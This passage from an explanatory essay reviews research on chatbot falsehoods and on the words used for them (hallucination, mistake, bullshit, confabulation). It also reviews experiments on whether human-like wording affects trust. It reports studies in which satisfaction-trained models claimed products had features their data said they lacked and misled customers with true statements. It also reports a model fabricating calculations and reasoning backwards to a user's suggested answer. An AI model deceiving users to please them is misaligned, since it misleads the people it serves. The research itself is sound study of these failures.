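Kaiqu Liang of Princeton University and colleagues try to measure indifference itself in *Machine Bullshit*. They compare what a model tells a user with what it "believes". To find the belief, they put a multiple-choice question to the model and record the probability, p, that it gives to a statement being true. The claim, y, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

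BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims over many cases:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief when the model claims "true", μ₀ is the average when it claims "false", σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of cases in which it claims "true". An index near 1 means the claims are only weakly related to the beliefs.

Suppose a shop assistant thinks the probabilities that four televisions have OLED screens are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A sincere assistant says "yes" for the first two and "no" for the others. The average belief is 0.85 for the "yes" answers and 0.15 for the "no" answers, the standard deviation of all four beliefs is about 0.354, and q is 0.5. So r is 0.7 / 0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99, and the index is 0.01. Other assistants would score as follows.

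| Assistant | Televisions described as OLED | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Picks at random | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Consistent liar | 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Says yes to everything | All four | Undefined | None |

The consistent liar gets the same score as the sincere assistant, as Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit requires, so a low index doesn't prove honesty. The researchers tell the two apart by the sign of r. The letting agent in the last row, who calls every street quiet, is a more awkward case. This agent is a perfect example of Frankfurt's bullshitter, but the formula gives no score because it needs some "no" answers to compare with the "yes" answers.

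The main data came from 1,200 imaginary shopping conversations. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the customer only the prices. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table. They tested two small Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on all 3,600 versions, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

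The training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the table had no entry, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of replies receiving the top rating after training.

In one conversation, a customer asked which of three televisions had an OLED screen. Before training, Llama-2-7b replied that the information did not specify the panel type for the first two and that the third was not OLED. After training, it said the first two could deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

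The researchers found that the models' answers to the multiple-choice questions had changed much less than their claims. They conclude that the training weakened the link between the information in the table and what the models told customers, rather than confusing the models about the products. This is the best evidence so far that training on ratings can produce something like indifference to truth. The customers could not see the table, so they rated pleasing claims just as highly when they were false.

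"Bullshit" may not be the right word for all of it. A human sales assistant who reads that a television lacks a feature and tells a customer it has that feature is lying. If the assistant says every television has the feature, a single sale doesn't show whether the assistant is lying or has stopped looking at the table. The index detects only the pattern over many cases.

Liang and colleagues also used another language model to look for four kinds of misleading language. All four became more common in the shopping conversations, and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, rose the most, by 57.8%. It also did nearly twice as much damage to customers' choices as before. These labels are less reliable than the index, because agreement between people who labelled the same texts was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where at least 80% of them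 did agree, the model's labels always matched theirs.

The evidence for two larger models is weak. The researchers report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which looks like almost total indifference. But they calculated these scores only from cases where the truth was unfavourable, such as an investment fund with high risks. A correlation can't be calculated without variation, so an honest assistant that disclosed every defect would have no score, because it would make the same claim each time. The correlations printed beside these scores also don't fit the formula. An r of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52, not 0.952, and a misplaced decimal point would explain the difference.

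The finding about training is sounder, but it concerns two small models trained with one kind of reward. Companies combine ratings with other training, including the automatic checks that reward correct answers, so nobody can infer the index of a late-2026 chatbot from these results.

### Do models represent what is true?

The index assumes that a model contains something that works like a belief. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, that found signs of this. Both a model's replies to questions about its own answers and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, help to predict whether an answer is correct. So a model can contain information about how likely an answer is to be true, even when the answer's wording doesn't show it.

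In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced which internal features of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced its output, and compared the result with the reasoning the model wrote down. For an easy square root, the model did the calculation it described. For the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, it gave a value with no sign of any calculation behind it. The researchers called this "bullshitting" and referred to Frankfurt. When a user suggested an answer beforehand, the model worked backwards and chose an intermediate figure that would lead to that answer, which the researchers called motivated reasoning.

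These are a few detailed examples from one model, so they don't show how often each kind of reasoning occurs. But they undermine any general verdict on whether a model's text depends on the facts. The model calculated its answer in the square-root case but not in the cosine case, yet it showed the same sort of confident working in both, and a reader could not have told the difference from the text.

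The same study suggests why models invent some facts and decline to supply others. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended by default to say that it could not answer, but features that respond to familiar names suppressed this default. If a name was familiar but the model had few facts to go with it, those features could still suppress the default, and the model would guess.

Fan and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. They asked several models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but struggled with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to encourage a guess but not to make it right.

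Reasoning first may help a model decline to answer, though the evidence is mixed. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 declined significantly more questions when it reasoned before answering, especially about obscure items. They found the opposite trend in DeepSeek's models and cite a 2025 study in which reasoning made models decline less often.

### What search changed

Hicks, Humphries and Slater predicted in 2024 that connecting chatbots to databases or search engines would not solve the problem. Fan and colleagues tested this directly by putting the same questions to the same models with and without web search. The questions covered law, medicine, research papers and programming, and each was followed by two more. In the first three fields, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge looked up the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if its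 source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, the judge looked for invented software packages and functions instead.

| Hallucination rate | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, all fields | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, all fields | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, law | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, law | 33.5% | 35.6% |

Search halved the overall rate for one model and cut it by more than a quarter for the other, but it did not help GPT-5.2-thinking with law. It was most effective at reducing invented sources. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

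As predicted, search was therefore not a complete solution, but better information helped more than expected. Part of the remaining problem arose because many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they cited papers whose details they had not read. A student who does this is certainly bullshitting, but with a chatbot, engineers can at least provide access to the file and test whether it then reports the contents accurately.

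Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so these rates do not describe everyday use. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking with search had already reached 95.1%, close to the limit set by mistakes in the test. Accuracy can also suffer in long conversations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later ones, apparently because the model was building on its own earlier text.

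A Google test supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on questions for which it could search. The two sets contained different questions, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of search.

Newer systems still cite sources that don't support their claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports a study in which one in nine claims in those summaries lacked support in the cited sources. An unsupported claim may still be true, so this figure is not the share of claims that were false, but a reader who relies on the citation is misinformed about the evidence.

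Searching also helps only if the system finds the right page and uses it. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation that Full Fact had already published articles correcting. For a longer study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented old figures as current, and others applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

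Kalai and colleagues explain that search alone cannot remove such errors, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive.

Developers' own figures are much lower, and they depend heavily on the method. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Within hours, OpenAI changed this to 2% and lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. In both versions, the newer model hallucinated far less often than the older one, but a user could not treat "2%" as the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

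### Reliable answers and concern for truth

Average accuracy can also hide how dependable a model is on a single question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to answer correctly every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved looking at images.

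Some of that fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The five models also solved every group of related questions at least once in four tries, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Getting an easy question right one day and wrong the next would suggest carelessness in a person, but a chatbot that selects its words partly at random can do the same without any attitude to the question. Its inconsistency is therefore evidence about its reliability, but only weak evidence about whether it is concerned with truth.

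High reliability is equally weak evidence of concern for truth. In 2026, AI systems contributed to computer-checked proofs about some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and one of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Mathematicians write these proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A model may propose a step merely because it resembles steps in other proofs, but the program rejects the step if it is invalid, however convincing it looks.

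Mathematicians can therefore trust a proof that the program has checked, even if Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that the model doesn't care about truth. They still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, and the check does not cover a chatbot's summary of the proof in ordinary English.

No program can check the answers to most questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether a street is quiet at night. A chatbot's answer may be based on a reliable survey or on the usual wording of property advertisements. The two answers may look the same unless they include a source that the user can open or a statement of uncertainty.

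## What do "hallucination", "mistake" and "bullshit" suggest about a chatbot?

If a chatbot recommends a book that doesn't exist, its user might say that it hallucinated the book, made a mistake or was bullshitting. A person who hallucinates a book believes it is there, a person who names a nonexistent book by mistake was trying to name a real one, and a person who bullshits doesn't care whether the book exists. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to "hallucination", and to "mistake" when it implies an attempt to say something true, because they think both words wrongly imply that chatbots care about truth.

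### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

Computer scientists were using the word "hallucination" by the 1980s, in work on language processing and image enhancement, according to Bergstrom and Ogbunu's article in Undark. A program that enlarges a small photograph of a face has to add pixels the photograph doesn't contain, so it fills them in from what faces usually look like. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, report that researchers around the year 2000 called this hallucination and considered it an asset. Others later applied the word to failures, such as captioning programs mentioning objects that were not in the picture and translation programs producing fluent sentences unrelated to the original.

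In these uses, a hallucination was anything in the output that the input did not support, whether or not it was true. Suppose a newspaper article says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and a chatbot's summary says March 1932. The month is correct, but the article doesn't give it, so by the older standard it is a hallucination. If the article misprints the year as 1923 and the summary repeats it, the wrong year is not a hallucination, because it came from the article.

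The "hallucination rates" that people quote may measure different things. Fan and colleagues counted unsupported claims, whether or not they were true, while other tests count wrong answers.

Maleki and her co-authors searched fourteen databases for documents from January 2013 to October 2023 and found 333 that defined "hallucination" for language models. They found no agreed definition. Even among machine translation researchers, some described hallucinations as "fluent but inadequate" and others as "abnormal and unrelated". Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hardly anyone outside computer science had defined the term. Maleki and her co-authors used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract the main points of the definitions in each field, and these ranged from factual incorrectness to nonsense.

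OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Pantsar and Fabry quote, combined the two senses by defining hallucinating as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". In a footnote, OpenAI recognised that the word might give people a wrong idea of how the model learns, but kept using it.

In the abstract of *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, reproduced on Language Log, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that many terms in the field, such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent", combine a narrow technical definition with broader human-like associations. The word "strategic" may be unfair to the image researchers, who had no chatbots to promote. It better describes people who noticed the double meaning and kept using "hallucination".

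### What the word implies

Psychologists define a hallucination, roughly, as a perceptual experience that no stimulus causes. In everyday speech, the word also implies that the person's senses usually work and that the person believes what they seem to see. These implications fit chatbots to different degrees.

Chatbots that handle only text have no senses, as "ChatGPT is bullshit" points out. The comparison with human hallucination is closer for models that also process images. If such a model reports steam above a mug that has none, it has described something that isn't there, in a kind of image it usually describes correctly. Nobody has shown that the model experiences anything, but the older use of "hallucination" for errors in captions seems reasonable.

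The implication that something normally works and has gone wrong is also less misleading than Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest. They are right that the same process produces a chatbot's true and false answers, if that process is next-word prediction. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also had a mechanism that made it decline questions by default, which a familiar name could wrongly suppress. That mechanism usually works and sometimes fails, though it has little in common with eyesight.

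The columnist of KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* preferred the word "hallucination" because it implies sincerity. A driver who panics at a hallucinated deer in the road isn't bullshitting, because the driver believes in the deer. The columnist adds that every word from a language model is a hallucination, and that most of them happen to be true. Used this broadly, "hallucination" covers exactly what the Glasgow authors call bullshit, and the two words differ only in whether the speaker believes what it says. The evidence on that point does not favour "hallucination". After training, the models in Liang and colleagues' shopping conversations made claims that did not match their own multiple-choice answers, unlike the driver, whose panic matches a sincere belief.

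Some critics reject the word "hallucination" for a reason unrelated to whether it makes people trust chatbots. According to Maleki and colleagues, Østergaard and a co-author complained in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that it associates software faults with a symptom of mental illness and so adds to the stigma patients already face.

### Whose aim does a mistake miss?

Making a mistake means aiming at something and missing. People don't usually say that a kitchen scale made a mistake when it reads 20 grams too heavy, but they do say so of a cook who misreads the dial. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen apply the same standard to AI. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they write that it "does not make 'mistakes'", and elsewhere they recommend "errors" instead.

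Pantsar and Fabry keep the word "mistake" but define it by what developers aim for. Developers train a chatbot further after pretraining so that its output will be grammatical, factually correct and inoffensive, and output that falls short of one of these aims is a mistake. Pantsar and Fabry distinguish this from a bug, where software doesn't run as its programmers intended. A chatbot that invents a book is probably running as intended, because its developers built a system that gives correct answers most of the time, and that design is bound to produce some false ones. Pantsar and Fabry therefore suggest that "issue", programmers' broader term for a problem with software, may be even more accurate.

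Hicks, Humphries and Slater would reject this account because they think OpenAI designed ChatGPT to sound convincing. If they are right, an invented book that convinces the reader is a success by the designers' standard, not a mistake. But since 2024 developers have begun training models with automatic checks that reward correct answers, and OpenAI published a lower hallucination rate when it launched GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence against their view. Companies may also want their chatbots to sound convincing, but they treat false answers as a defect.

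A developer's aims can still differ from a user's. The shopping models' false claims produced customer satisfaction, which their training rewarded, so they were errors only from the customers' point of view. "Mistake" is therefore acceptable when it is clear whose purpose an answer has failed, but speakers seldom make that clear. Calling the answer "wrong" avoids this problem, because an answer that doesn't match the facts is wrong whatever anyone's aims were.

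### When a metaphor fails

Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" all obscure what chatbots do, and they use a theory of metaphor to explain why. According to George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, a metaphor helps people understand one domain (the target) through another they know better (the source). For example, people who think of the mind as a machine may say "I'm a little rusty today". The metaphor works because they can match features of machines with features of mental life.

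A metaphor can fail because its source and target are too different. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out that a snake may kill you. A metaphor can also fail because nobody knows how to match the two domains, and Pantsar and Fabry make this complaint about "mathematics is poetry". Or the source may be unclear. They think "life is hell" explains little, because descriptions of hell vary and most people understand life better. They apply these tests to the words for chatbots' false statements.

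| Word | Too little similarity | No workable match | Unclear source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Chatbots have no conscious perception | Hallucinating is perceiving, but chatbots produce language | Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are |
| Confabulation | Chatbots have no personal past to misremember | No objection | Researchers apply the word to different faults of memory, language and belief |
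| Bullshit | Chatbots don't engage in activities or have agendas | No objection | People's everyday understanding of the word probably varies |

The test for an unclear source is too strict. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but "computer virus" is a good metaphor because people only need to know that both things copy themselves and spread. The metaphor also works despite large differences, such as a computer virus having no proteins and causing no fever, because a difference does harm only if it leads people to expect the wrong thing.

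Pantsar and Fabry argue more convincingly that some people may not notice that "hallucinate" is a metaphor. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer does no harm, because almost everyone knows that it doesn't really want anything. People are less sure what mental states, if any, a chatbot has, so some may take "ChatGPT hallucinates" literally. The argument depends on how many people do so, which experiments would have to measure, but not on a precise definition of hallucination.

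### Does "bullshit" make chatbots seem less human?

The Glasgow authors wanted a word that would not imply that chatbots care about truth, but "bullshit", the word they chose, also describes something people do. Pantsar and Fabry object that even "soft bullshit" presupposes too much, because its definition refers to the speaker's intentions and a chatbot has none. This objection isn't strong, because the definition requires only that the speaker does not intend to mislead anyone about an agenda, and something without an agenda trivially meets that condition.

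Pantsar and Fabry have a stronger objection to the claim that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. "ChatGPT is bullshit" uses Dennett's intentional stance to attribute an intention to mislead to ChatGPT, and they reply that describing a system as having an intention does not give it one. Dennett might not have accepted this reply, since he thought that having beliefs is largely a matter of behaving in ways that others can predict by assuming you have them. But if the intention belongs to OpenAI's designers, as the paper also suggests, then the company is the hard bullshitter, not the chatbot.

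Pantsar and Fabry also assume that "bullshit" is a metaphor here. But "ChatGPT is bullshit" defines the word and argues that ChatGPT literally satisfies the definition, so a theory of metaphor can't refute its argument. Most people who see the paper's title, however, have not read the definition. They think of bullshitters as people who couldn't be bothered to check the facts, or who want something. The word may therefore lead them to see the chatbot as lazy or scheming rather than honest but confused.

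Whichever word people choose, much of this impression comes from grammar. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The subject of "says" is normally a speaker who means something, so the sentence presents ChatGPT as one. Freire and colleagues think such verbs may strengthen anthropomorphism without being its real cause. "ChatGPT is bullshitting" has the same structure, as does Scientific American's statement that chatbots "make stuff up". Bender and Inie deny that AI can "make up" facts.

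### Other words for false answers

NIST, the US standards agency, calls chatbots' false statements "confabulation". The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, defended that word in 2023, explaining that people confabulate when the brain convincingly fills a gap in memory, without intending to deceive anyone. Pantsar and Fabry answer that this kind of confabulation concerns events in a person's own past, and a chatbot has no such past. That is true, but the comparison describes one kind of error well. A model that recognises a name, lacks the person's birthday and supplies a likely one is filling a gap. The comparison doesn't fit a model that repeats a popular myth from its training text, because there was no gap to fill. The word may also be becoming less popular. In the abstract of the version of their paper published in *Synthese* in 2026, Pantsar and Fabry discuss only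 hallucinating and bullshitting as popular metaphors.

Maleki and colleagues collected other terms and preferred "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization". "Fabrication" doesn't imply that a chatbot has senses or a memory, but it usually suggests deliberate invention, as when the police fabricate evidence. "Stochastic parroting" means repeating patterns from the training data without understanding them, so it would apply to correct answers too. "Hasty generalization" is a fault in reasoning, which doesn't seem to describe making up a book. Pantsar and Fabry ask what a metaphor adds to plain words such as "inaccurate" or "wrong". For an individual false answer, it doesn't seem to add anything.

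Bender and Inie want to change much more than the name for errors. They follow the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics". McDermott wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what the program was supposed to show. The researcher should name it "G0034" and then try to convince people that it understands something. Bender, Inie and their colleague Zukerman sorted human-like wording into eight categories, which Glessmer (2026) summarises in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*. The categories include words for thinking, emotion and communication, comparisons with human roles such as "tutor", and biological metaphors such as a model that "consumes" data.

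In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) suggest replacements for most of these categories. The replacements describe systems by what people use them for, and make people the subjects of the sentences. Here are some ordinary sentences rewritten along these lines.

| Usual wording | Reworded |
|---|---|
| I asked the chatbot for a book on canals, and it hallucinated one. | I typed in a request for a book on canals, and the output named a book that doesn't exist. |
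| The chatbot helped the students to write their essays. | The students used the chatbot to write their essays. |
| The model is good at summarising contracts, but it makes mistakes. | The model is good for summarising contracts, but its output contains errors. |

The sentence about the students improves most, because it now makes clear who was responsible for the essays. The sentence about the book is longer, but it explains what was wrong with the answer. Bender and Inie's own substitute for "hallucination", "undesirable output", would have been vaguer. It also covers rude replies and unwelcome truths, and it might not cover the false claims that delighted the shopping customers.

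They justify the phrase by arguing that desirable and undesirable outputs do not differ fundamentally within the system, only for the people who interpret them. The research on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that this is too sweeping. The model's internal activity when it worked out an answer differed from its activity when it merely produced one, and a vocabulary for chatbots should let people express that difference.

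The replacements are not all neutral either. Bender and Inie propose the name "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for an AI agent (a system that can operate other software), partly because they like the unpleasant sound of the acronym, PUSM. But "unverified" would be false for a system whose proofs a separate program checks line by line. Unlike McDermott's "G0034", an insulting name can settle a question in advance, just as a flattering one can.

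### How common human-like wording is

Researchers use such language about their own systems. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether language models could be conscious, identified anthropomorphic terms in 32 of 81 papers that dealt with language models, or about 40%.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, automated the task. Their program finds a sentence about a technical object such as "the model" or "the algorithm", hides those words, and has a language model predict a pronoun for the gap. The score is

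A = log (probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)

where human pronouns include "he" and "she" and non-human ones include "it". A score of 0 means that both are equally likely. A score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely.

They applied it to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, about 55,000 papers in computational linguistics, and nearly 14,000 news headlines about research. The papers' scores rose steadily over the period, and papers on language models scored among the highest. Headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on.

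These changes start from a low level. In a random sample of sentences that the researchers also labelled by hand, the average score was −3.28, which means a non-human pronoun was roughly 27 times as likely as a human one. The score also measures how a sentence is built rather than what it claims. One high-scoring example states that language models "don't actually think" and tend to make elementary mistakes, and a reader who believed it would trust chatbots less.

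How often people use anthropomorphic wording doesn't show whether it influences readers either. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people texts with and without such wording and found no substantial immediate effect on their views of AI.

### Calling it bullshit in the classroom

Michael Townsen Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the word "bullshit" might dissuade students from using chatbots. He thought students who came to class unprepared were handing their thinking to a machine that only acted as if it understood, even though the students themselves probably understood more than they realised.

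Routledge thinks the word "bullshit" makes teaching harder. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier, and a study in which markers failed to detect 94% of the AI-written coursework submitted by researchers. In his view, calling all output bullshit encourages universities to impose bans they cannot enforce or to return to supervised exams, which may reward shallow memorising. He would rather teach students how the systems work and how to question their answers. Students also have good uses for a chatbot, such as compiling a reading list or practising a debate, and condemning all output does not help them tell good uses from bad.

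The survey can't show what effect the word has, since use might have risen even faster without it. A lecturer could tell students that all chatbot text is bullshit to make them check every answer, but checking everything equally isn't practical, and students need to learn where errors are likely. A chatbot's answer citing an obscure reference deserves more suspicion than its answer naming the capital of France, but "bullshit", in the Glasgow sense, applies to both.

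Routledge suggests more specific terms. "Botsplaining" is a confident explanation with no basis, and "botlicking" refers to the threat that flattering responses pose to critical thinking. Both words still describe chatbots by analogy with people, so Pantsar and Fabry would presumably dislike them. "Botlicking" is more useful in a classroom, because students can learn to recognise flattery as they read, but can identify botsplaining only after finding out that the explanation has no basis.

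## Does human-like description make people trust chatbots more?

A solicitor who reads that a chatbot "understands" case law may come to believe that it knows the law, say in a survey that its answers are trustworthy, or put one of its citations into a brief without looking up the case. Only the last is uncritical acceptance, and it doesn't follow from the other two. People can think a chatbot is clever and still check its citations, or say they distrust it but copy its answer because a deadline is near. The third step of the Glasgow argument is that misleading words make people check chatbot text less than they should, which is a claim about behaviour. Most experiments on wording have instead measured what people believe or say.

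### Two descriptions of the same product

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented sixteen AI products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two services for diagnosing illness, and wrote a human-like and a plain pitch for each product. One pitch for a personal assistant called Cameron said it was powered by artificial intelligence, and the other said "automatic pattern matching". In two online studies, 954 people saw all eight pairs, each with one human-like pitch and one plain pitch. They were asked which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, which they thought would give its users better output, or both questions in turn. The researchers chose at random which product in each pair got the human-like pitch, so people should have picked that product about half the time if wording made no difference.

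They chose it about half the time, in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51.0%) when thinking of their own use and 2,529 of 4,968 (50.9%) when thinking of users in general. Neither figure differs significantly from half, and with this many choices an overall preference of 53% would very likely have shown up.

In the first study, people chose some products more often when the pitch used words for thinking, such as "know" or "decide". The researchers then gave each group of products a different kind of human-like wording and repeated the test with new participants. The percentages below are for products that participants were choosing for their own use.

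| Products | Wording in study 1 | Chose human-like version | Wording in study 2 | Chose human-like version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders and personal assistants | Thinking | 56.5% | Acting | 55.0% |
| Vehicles and drones | Acting | 47.3% | Biology | 49.2% |
| Legal and health advice | Biology | 47.6% | Communicating | 51.1% |
| Tutors and shopping aids | Communicating | 51.6% | Thinking | 49.8% |

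People still preferred the human-like versions of the recommenders and assistants when the wording changed, but words for thinking had no effect on preferences for the tutors and shopping aids. Human-like wording may therefore help to sell some kinds of product, but there is no sign that any particular kind of word works for all of them. Age also seemed to matter, but the pattern doesn't suggest an explanation. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like versions and people over 65 the plain ones, but these groups had only 26 and 37 members.

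Plain wording sometimes increased trust because participants misunderstood it. One participant trusted Cameron with personal data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that automatic pattern matching was AI. Another preferred a legal product because they thought it didn't use neural networks, which the plain pitch had called "weighted networks". Two of the four researchers, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, recommend this sort of rewording, and these comments are awkward for them because readers who distrust AI can't apply that distrust to a product they don't recognise as AI.

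The study is limited evidence about chatbots because few of the products resembled one and participants judged them without seeing any output. Some participants said they distrusted both products and chose the one they distrusted less, which a forced choice records as trust. The design would also miss an effect that spread to both products, for example if reading about one "intelligent" assistant made AI in general seem cleverer.

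### Longer reading

Hou and colleagues gave people much more to read and found no substantial effect of human-like wording on views of AI. Between January and May 2026, they asked Americans for their opinions, gave them seven or eight pages of edited articles, and then asked again. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, and used either human-like or plain wording. For example, people given the human-like wording read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the plain wording read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 remained, including 97 in a separate group that read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

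They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can give evidence that there is no meaningful effect. The thirteen outcomes covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no meaningful effect of wording on twelve outcomes and were inconclusive on one.

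The evidence is weaker for language models alone. Of thirteen outcomes, seven favoured no effect and five were inconclusive. The other, a question about competence at teaching, weakly favoured an effect, but with that many outcomes one weak result could easily be due to chance.

People who read the warnings became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000) and less confident that anyone can test AI systems for safety (Bayes factor about 37). One reading session can therefore change some opinions, which makes the lack of change in the main groups more informative. That lack of change suggests that readers respond more to what an article claims than to the verbs it uses.

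Before and after reading the articles, participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words. Articles that described language models in human-like terms did not make them use more human-like wording than plain articles did, and the evidence for no difference was strong. If such wording does spread from journalists to the public, one sitting is not enough to show it. Hou and colleagues did not ask whether participants would believe a chatbot's answer, so their study bears on opinions about AI and only indirectly on trust.

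### From beliefs about minds to reliance

Videos had a clearer effect on what people believed. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. In between, the "machine" video explained how a language model generates text, the "tool" video described what it is useful for, and the "companion" video presented it as a possible social partner with intentions.

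Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as knowing things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had drawn their own conclusions. A five-minute presentation can evidently change what people think a language model is.

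People who had watched the companion video, the most human-like presentation, gave the lowest average rating when asked how much they trusted the output of language models, 4.31 out of 7. People who had watched the tool video gave the highest, 4.77, and the other two groups were in between. Perhaps a tool sounds more dependable than a companion, at least to someone who wants facts.

In August 2025, the researchers showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people and also measured reliance. Participants answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with a reply from Theta, a fictitious language model. Half of the replies were wrong, and half of the replies in each group, right and wrong, contained a contradiction. For example, one reply gave the correct answer of 7 seconds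 but later gave around 30 seconds as the time food stays in the oesophagus. The main measure of reliance was how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta.

The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they relied on Theta. Participants agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video.

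The companion video could still have a small effect on how often people agree with Theta. Across the sample, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, with the odds of agreement about 1.18 times as high for each extra point on the seven-point scale. Ratings of emotional capacities did not predict agreement. In the first study, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If attributing cognitive capacities caused people to agree more, which is the assumption most favourable to the Glasgow argument, that half point would raise agreement only from 75% to about 76.6%. The companion group agreed about 1.5 percentage points more often than the average of the other groups, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

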